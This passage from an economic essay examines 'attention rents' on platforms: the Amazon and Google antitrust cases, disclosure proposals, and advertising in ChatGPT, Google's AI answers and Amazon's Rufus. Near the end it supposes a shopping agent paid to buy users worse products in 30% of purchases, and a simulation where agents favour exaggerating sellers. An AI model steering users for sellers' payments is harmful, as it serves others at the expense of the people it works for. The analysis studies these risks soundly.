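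No court has yet ruled on it. International Business Times reported that Judge John Chun let the case proceed but dismissed some of the states' claims, with a trial then planned for October 2026. The trial was later moved to 29 March 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025). Law360's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc* records that in February 2026 the FTC asked the judge to assume that Amazon had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to hide the purpose of its pricing rules, and that Amazon called the accusation inflammatory. The FTC says those rules created an artificial minimum price across online shops. They are central to the case, and the FTC could win on them without proving much about search results.

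In a separate federal lawsuit in 2026, the government alleges that Amazon manipulated its advertising auctions and secretly raised the prices that 1.2 million brands and sellers pay, according to WNYC's *The U.S. sues Amazon again*. In the type of auction that Yu describes, a seller who wins a place pays the next-highest bid for each click. Amazon gives sellers only summary figures on winning bids, so they can't easily check whether they were charged the right price.

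Amazon replied that the FTC had misrepresented the auctions and picked its evidence selectively. It also defends its models, which place advertisements based on the search and how likely the shopper is to be interested. It cites surveys by the research firm Kantar in which consumers rated its advertising the most useful and relevant. But relevance would not answer the main allegation, because Amazon could overcharge sellers even if the page served shoppers well. In that case it would be collecting a pecuniary rent but no attention rent.

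### The Google judgment

A court has already made a finding about Google much like the one the FTC wants about Amazon. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside search results. According to a *Client Alert* from the law firm Jenner & Block, the judge relied partly on an internal study in which Google found that it could lower the quality of its search product without losing revenue. Google also admitted that it changed the product without worrying that users might leave, which the judge called "something only a firm with monopoly power could do".

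Google's own research is the best evidence available that a dominant platform can get away with worse results, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that competition is a click away. The research does not establish that Google deliberately made its organic results worse, only that it could have done so. The judge also accepted that Google had long been the best search engine.

The judge also had a different explanation for why users stayed with Google. It paid to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones, and rivals faced high capital costs and a competitor with a famous brand and far more data. O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato put more weight on users' trust in the ranking. If defaults were the main reason users stayed, giving rivals better access might do more than the authors expect. A later ruling, reported by PPC Land, barred Google from keeping exclusive distribution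 contracts but did not force it to sell its Chrome browser or Android operating system.

The judgment reached a stronger conclusion about financial gain than any of the Amazon studies. Slides from the Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* quote its conclusion that Google earned monopoly profits by charging more than a competitive price for text advertisements. That comes close to a legal finding of pecuniary rent. The judgment also found that text advertisements had got worse for advertisers, who received less information about the searches that triggered their advertisements and could no longer opt out of Google's keyword matching.

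The result depended on how the judge defined the market. He found no monopoly in search advertising as a whole, which includes ads on Amazon and social media. Google had 74% of that market, but its share was slowly falling, and Amazon had entered and grown very quickly. Google and Amazon, the two companies that feature most in the theory, therefore compete for the same advertisers. This limits how far either can raise prices, at least for advertisers who can move their spending.

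### What creators earn on social media

Social media feeds have no organic ranking to compare with, so researchers have to look for indirect evidence. *"Rich-Get-Richer"?*, by Strauss, Jangho Yang and Mazzucato, uses the earnings of 104,719 creators from paying fans on Patreon in March of 2018, 2021 and 2024. Patreon does little to help people find creators, who mostly bring their audience from elsewhere, so the study groups creators by the one social network each uses and treats their earnings as a sign of how that network distributes attention.

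Among the highest-earning creators, earnings follow a power law, in which the number of creators earning an amount *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^α. A lower α means more inequality. In 2024, α was 1.8 for YouTube and 1.84 for Instagram, whose α had been about 2.1 in 2021. With Instagram's 2021 α, about 8% of the creators above a given level of earnings would make at least ten times that level, compared with about 14% with its 2024 α. The median creator also earned less on the more unequal networks, making $47 a month from a YouTube audience and $72 from a Twitter audience.

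The authors regard recommendation algorithms that favour already popular creators as a plausible cause of unequal earnings. But this inequality does not measure attention rent, because a feed that showed everyone what they most wanted could still send most of them to the same few creators.

The study also cannot separate the algorithm's effect from other causes. Its data cover only creators' earnings, which equal the attention a creator receives, multiplied by the share of that attention that turns into subscriptions and by the revenue from each subscription. Suppose that in 2021 every Instagram creator earned the same amount per unit of attention, and that by 2024 a creator with ten times the attention earned about twice as much per unit, perhaps because well-known people had become better at selling subscriptions. That alone would lower α from 2.1 to 1.84, with no change in how Instagram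 distributed attention. A change in which creators join Patreon could have a similar effect. The study also relies on estimates for many of the missing earnings, because creators with the most paying subscribers were the least likely to disclose theirs.

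## Mandatory disclosure and the extension to AI systems

O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato want large platforms to publish their operating metrics, the internal measures they use to manage users' attention. They prefer this to rules about what a page must contain, mainly because regulators don't yet know enough to write good rules.

O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato also consider some direct rules. A law could reserve the top positions on a results page for organic results. It could require exact matches to come first, so that someone who types a brand name sees that brand before a rival that has paid for placement. It could also make social media companies honour lasting preferences that users set for their feeds.

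O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato concede that such rules are imperfect. Reserving the top positions would shut out a good new product whose seller has no other way to reach buyers, and it would achieve little if the platform let its organic ranking get worse. An exact-match rule helps a shopper who types the name of a particular kettle, but not one who types "kettle". Feed preferences help only the people who set them. Companies also redesign their pages far more often than legislatures amend laws.

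### What platforms would publish

The disclosure plan covers any product with more than 100 million monthly users. Every quarter its owner would report, for each product, country and type of device:

- the ad load, or share of the page or feed taken up by paid content
- clicks on organic and on paid results
- the traffic sent to outside websites
- the total fees that sellers pay.

Public companies publish quarterly accounts, but these cover only money, so a search engine's accounts leave out what happens to its users' attention. O'Reilly argued in an October 2023 talk, summarised in the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *AI and the attention economy* (2023), that financial reporting suits markets in which companies exercise their power through money.

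The breakdown by device matters because an average across devices can be misleading. Suppose ads take up 10% of a results page on computers and 30% on phones. If phones' share of searches rises from half to three-quarters, the average ad load rises from 20% to 25%, even though neither page has changed.

The plan also needs several measures at once. In the earlier example of a page with five slots, an advertisement gets 8% of clicks in the last slot and 40% in the first. The ad load is 20% either way, so only the click figures would show the move. Total fees are needed because a platform can raise one charge while another falls. If a seller pays £3 in commission and £2 for advertising on each lamp, and the commission rises to £4 while the advertising bill falls to £1, the seller still pays £5.

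### Would disclosure work?

The plan wouldn't require search engines to disclose their ranking formulas, which they keep secret because spammers would exploit them. This weakens the usual objection that openness helps people game the rankings. Learning that 22% of clicks on German phones go to advertisements doesn't help a spammer rank higher. The objection would be stronger against more detailed figures, such as clicks for each search term, which would show spammers which terms are most worth targeting.

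The platforms themselves have more to gain from gaming the numbers. If regulators track ad load, a company can show fewer but larger ads, or sell something the definition doesn't cover. In March 2026, for example, Amazon began rolling out sponsored prompts, which do not fit neatly into a count of paid listings.

Disclosure alone would probably change little. Few shoppers read quarterly reports, and the theory assumes that users often fail to notice when results get worse. Investors do read the reports, but a rising ad load may please them. Merchants would see more clearly what they pay in total, but many still couldn't afford to leave the platform.

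Regulators and courts would have more use for the figures. Google's internal study of lower search quality became public through an antitrust case, and regular reports would give authorities information before they sue. A regulator would also need a reliable count of sponsored places to enforce the cap that Yu favours.

None of the four figures measures quality, though. To measure it, a regulator would need to know where the advertised products ranked in the organic results and whether their buyers were satisfied.

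### The 2023 prediction about AI

The paper also discusses AI chatbots, which at the time didn't fit the pattern because they carried no advertising and gave an answer instead of a ranked list, so they had no positions to sell. But they sent little traffic to the websites whose material they used. Users also had to trust them more than a search engine, since a single answer comes with no alternatives on the page to compare it with, and this gave chatbots a stronger form of algorithmic authority.

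O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato predicted that AI companies would turn to extracting rents, as the older platforms had, and wanted disclosure to begin before that happened. In his Cambridge talk, O'Reilly said early disclosure matters even if the companies are doing their best, because without a record of how their systems behave in good times, it is hard to show later that the systems have got worse.

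OpenAI introduced advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026, for users of the free plan and of Go, a paid plan. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) described a sponsored link with small graphics at the bottom of the chat. John Battelle, a writer on the internet industry who used to run conferences with O'Reilly, thought it looked harmless and very much like Google's first advertisements 25 years earlier.

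ChatGPT's advertising programme had reached 89 countries by October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), and at the end of August OpenAI reported advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), so that rate is about 83 cents a year per weekly user.

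### What separates the advertisements from the answers

OpenAI selects advertisements with a system separate from the one that writes the answers. According to EconoTimes, the advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations of its content to find possible advertisements. A language model also reads the chat and suggests candidates. After checks on relevance, policy and the advertiser's budget, an auction sets the placement and price. The advertisement appears below the reply, with a neutral introduction written by another model.

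OpenAI labels the advertisements and says they do not influence ChatGPT's answers, a promise repeated in *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). If the system works as described, an advertiser can't buy a sentence in an answer. But even if separate software handles the ads, the company could still train the model that writes the answers to encourage whatever brings in more advertising, such as longer conversations about shopping.

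OpenAI has already changed its advertising format. In February it reserved the right to add new formats and objectives, which Battelle considered a very large loophole. In September it began testing "Sponsored Agents", which let users who click an advertisement talk to an agent that the advertiser pays for (OpenAI, *Reimagining advertising with AI*). In October it announced picture advertisements that appear while ChatGPT generates an image.

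At least one change has gone against advertisers' interests. At the launch, OpenAI said it would use a person's past chats to choose advertisements. In August, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that OpenAI chose them from the current conversation and not from past chats or memories.

In October 2024, Google began showing advertisements in the United States with AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results. In May 2025 it announced tests in AI Mode, its conversational search. A labelled advertisement can appear above, below or inside an overview. When Google selects advertisements to go inside, it considers both the search and the content of the overview, so the answer helps determine which advertisement the user sees.

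Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, recommends products from the same catalogue as its search page. MerchantSpring's *The Third Shelf* (2026) describes a study of Rufus by Autopilot, a company that advises brands. In June 2026, Autopilot's staff entered about 2,000 shopping queries into Amazon by hand, put the same questions to Rufus in ordinary language, and recorded about 13,500 recommendations. Sponsored listings made up 20.7% of the search results but 14% of Rufus's recommendations. Only 2.4% of the recommendations were advertised products that did not also appear in the unpaid search results.

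### An advertisement beside an answer

An advertisement below an unchanged answer creates little attention rent, because it displaces nothing useful and the user can skip it in a moment. An advertisement above or inside the answer creates more, because it delays or interrupts what the user came for. Either kind may bring the company a pecuniary rent if advertisers cannot reach the same people elsewhere.

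The bigger risk is that advertisers' payments will start to affect the answers, which would be harder to detect than on a search page because there is no organic list for comparison. A researcher could instead ask the same model the same questions with advertising switched on and off. If it recommended one brand of tent in 20% of conversations about camping without advertising and in 30% with it, advertising would be the likely cause of the increase. Comparing ChatGPT's free and expensive plans would not be enough, because subscribers may also get a better model.

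Amazon does have an organic list, but its assistant often recommends products that rank low on it or are missing from it. In Autopilot's study, 64% of the assistant's picks were outside the organic top ten, and about 40% did not appear on the results page at all. Some of the difference comes from personalisation, which seems strongest in clothing. If the assistant's picks are better for shoppers, the organic ranking is a poor standard for judging advertisements. If they are worse, the assistant is giving inferior advice even though hardly anyone can pay to be recommended. Testing this would require comparing how satisfied buyers were with their purchases.

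### Answers that keep the reader

O'Reilly and Strauss have continued this work at the AI Disclosures Project, part of the Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025), Strauss, O'Reilly and three colleagues examined how often AI search systems credit the websites they use. They took about 14,000 conversations from LMArena, a site where people compare models, and counted the relevant pages each system read and the pages it cited.

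Google's Gemini gave no clickable source in 92% of its answers. Sonar, a model from the AI search company Perplexity, visited about ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four. On identical questions, the systems added between about two and four and a half citations for every ten additional relevant pages they read, depending on the system. Strauss and his co-authors conclude that the companies could design their systems to credit more sources.

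Some of the results are harder to interpret. Gemini answered 34% of questions without fetching any page, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did so for 24%, but many questions don't need a search. GPT-4o also seemed to leave very few of its sources uncited. The authors think this is mostly because its logs listed only some of the pages it had read, which supports their call for a common logging standard. The models are now more than a year old, and they may cite sources differently in the companies' own apps.

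The study counted citations, not visits, so it can't show how many readers the websites lost. Their loss would not be an attention rent anyway under the 2023 definition, which is based on what users lose. Someone who wants to know how long to boil an egg is better off with the answer than with ten links to recipe sites. Users do lose if they need to check a claim and can't find its source, or if the sites that produced the information close for lack of readers. The first loss is an attention rent if the company could have provided the link but left it out to keep the user on its own page. The second takes years to appear, so it can't be detected by comparing today's results.

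### Agents that choose for the user

If an AI agent does the shopping, the user may never see a ranking. The five products in the earlier example are worth 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 to users. If every click is a purchase, the average purchase from a page in organic order is worth 8.77, because some people choose from the lower slots. An agent that always buys the best product gets the user a value of 10. If payment from a seller leads it to buy the worst one, the user gets 6, which is 4 less than the best product would have provided.

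The agent could do this in 30% of purchases and still deliver an average of 8.8, slightly more than the honest page. Shoppers would be better off than before and would have little reason to complain. But they would get 1.2 less per purchase than the agent could have delivered, so attention rent can grow even while the service improves.

In *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which shopping platforms compete for an agent's recommendation. Language models acted as the platforms, the agent and the user, and the requests came from real Amazon purchase histories for musical instruments, video games and sports equipment. Six platforms each proposed one product with an explanation. The agent ranked the best three, and the simulated user chose one of them or bought nothing.

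Two of the six platforms were told to exaggerate by using confident, one-sided language without inventing facts. Another two gave balanced explanations, and the last two stressed evidence and limitations. The exaggerating platforms made a third of the proposals but received 73–78% of the agent's first-place rankings.

Hong and colleagues then gave the agent a memory. After each purchase, the system recorded whether the platform's claims matched the user's simulated review. The agent could consult up to ten recent records for each platform. The exaggerators' share of first places fell to 36–41%, close to their share of the proposals. Users also bought the target product, which the real customer had rated highly, about 6 percentage points more often. This gain was much smaller than the shift in first places because users could still choose the second or third product. If the agent bought its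 own first choice, the whole shift would carry over to purchases.

The simulation also compared the agent with a shopper who enters one platform at random. With the agent, users bought the target product 4.2 to 4.8 times as often, but much of this follows from the set-up. On average 1.5 of the six platforms stocked the target, and each platform that did had at least an 80% chance of putting it forward. For the single platform, that gives

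0.80 × 1.5 ÷ 6 = 20%.

The agent asked all six. It missed the target only if the main stockist failed to offer it, a 20% chance, and each of the other five also failed, a 92% chance each:

1 − 0.20 × 0.92⁵ = 86.8%.

Real shoppers usually have some idea which shop sells guitars, so the advantage would be smaller in practice. Increasing the number of platforms from 6 to 24 did not help either. The target was more likely to be among the proposals, but users bought it 13 percentage points less often because the agent still showed only three products.

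Nobody in the simulation paid for a position, so the exaggerators' success is not by itself evidence of attention rent. If an agent falls for sales talk because its developers don't know how to prevent that, it is merely a poor agent. But if its owner knew that a memory would help and left the memory out because the exaggerating shops paid higher commissions, users' losses would fit the definition of attention rent exactly.

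### Competition between AI companies

The theory requires a dominant platform, but AI companies still compete hard. If people switch to another assistant when one gives worse answers, its owner can't profit from steering them for long. Google also looks less secure than it did in 2023. Its shares fell by more than 12% in one day in late October 2026. Battelle attributes the fall to evidence that AI answer engines are weakening Google's search business.

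OpenAI introduced advertising while it faced strong rivals, so advertising alone doesn't show that an AI company is dominant. Its advertising revenue, at 83 cents per weekly user, is also small for a service that is expensive to run. O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato were right that advertising would come, but the evidence does not yet show that AI companies are collecting rents from it.

Competition for users may also conceal dependence on an older platform. MerchantSpring cites a study by the marketing agency Peak Ace in which about 45% of the products in ChatGPT's shopping displays exactly matched items in Google Shopping's top 40. If ChatGPT relies on Google's ranking, a distortion in that ranking could affect even people who have switched from Google to ChatGPT. The overlap does not prove this, since two good systems would often recommend the same popular products.

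O'Reilly worries more about lock-in. In an essay quoted by Battelle (2026), in *Missing Mechanisms*, he warns that advertising "may be creeping into answers" and that an assistant's memory ties people to one provider. Someone who has spent a year telling an assistant about her work and family has to start again if she switches. The AI Disclosures Project has launched an initiative for portable AI memory, listed in its *Missing Mechanisms for the Human+AI Economy*, and is developing a marketplace that would pay authors for skills that improve AI agents. Portable memory would make it easier to leave, but people who can't tell that their answers have got worse would have no reason to use it.

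These projects reflect a broader change in O'Reilly's approach since 2023, which he has summed up as a move "from disclosures to protocols to markets". In the lecture *What Happened to Silicon Valley?*, published in November, O'Reilly (2026) calls for mechanism design, the branch of economics that tries to set rules under which self-interested people produce a good result for everyone. He favours open systems that let users move their data and competing services work together.

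In the lecture, given at Johns Hopkins University, O'Reilly also returned to attention rents. According to 商傳媒's *科技教父蒂姆·奧雷利示警 矽谷正從價值創造轉向價值萃取* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, he contrasted early Google, where few searches returned advertisements, with an Amazon page that had 16 advertisements and 4 organic results. He likened using copyrighted work without permission to build AI to enclosing common land. This complaint concerns how the companies obtained their material, so it would apply even if every assistant gave the best possible answer.

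The case for early disclosure holds even when competition is strong, because a record made now would show whether answers got worse if one company later became dominant. ChatGPT already exceeds the proposed threshold of 100 million monthly users. Amazon reports that the technology behind its assistant helped more than 300 million customers in 2025, but an annual total does not show how many used it in a typical month.
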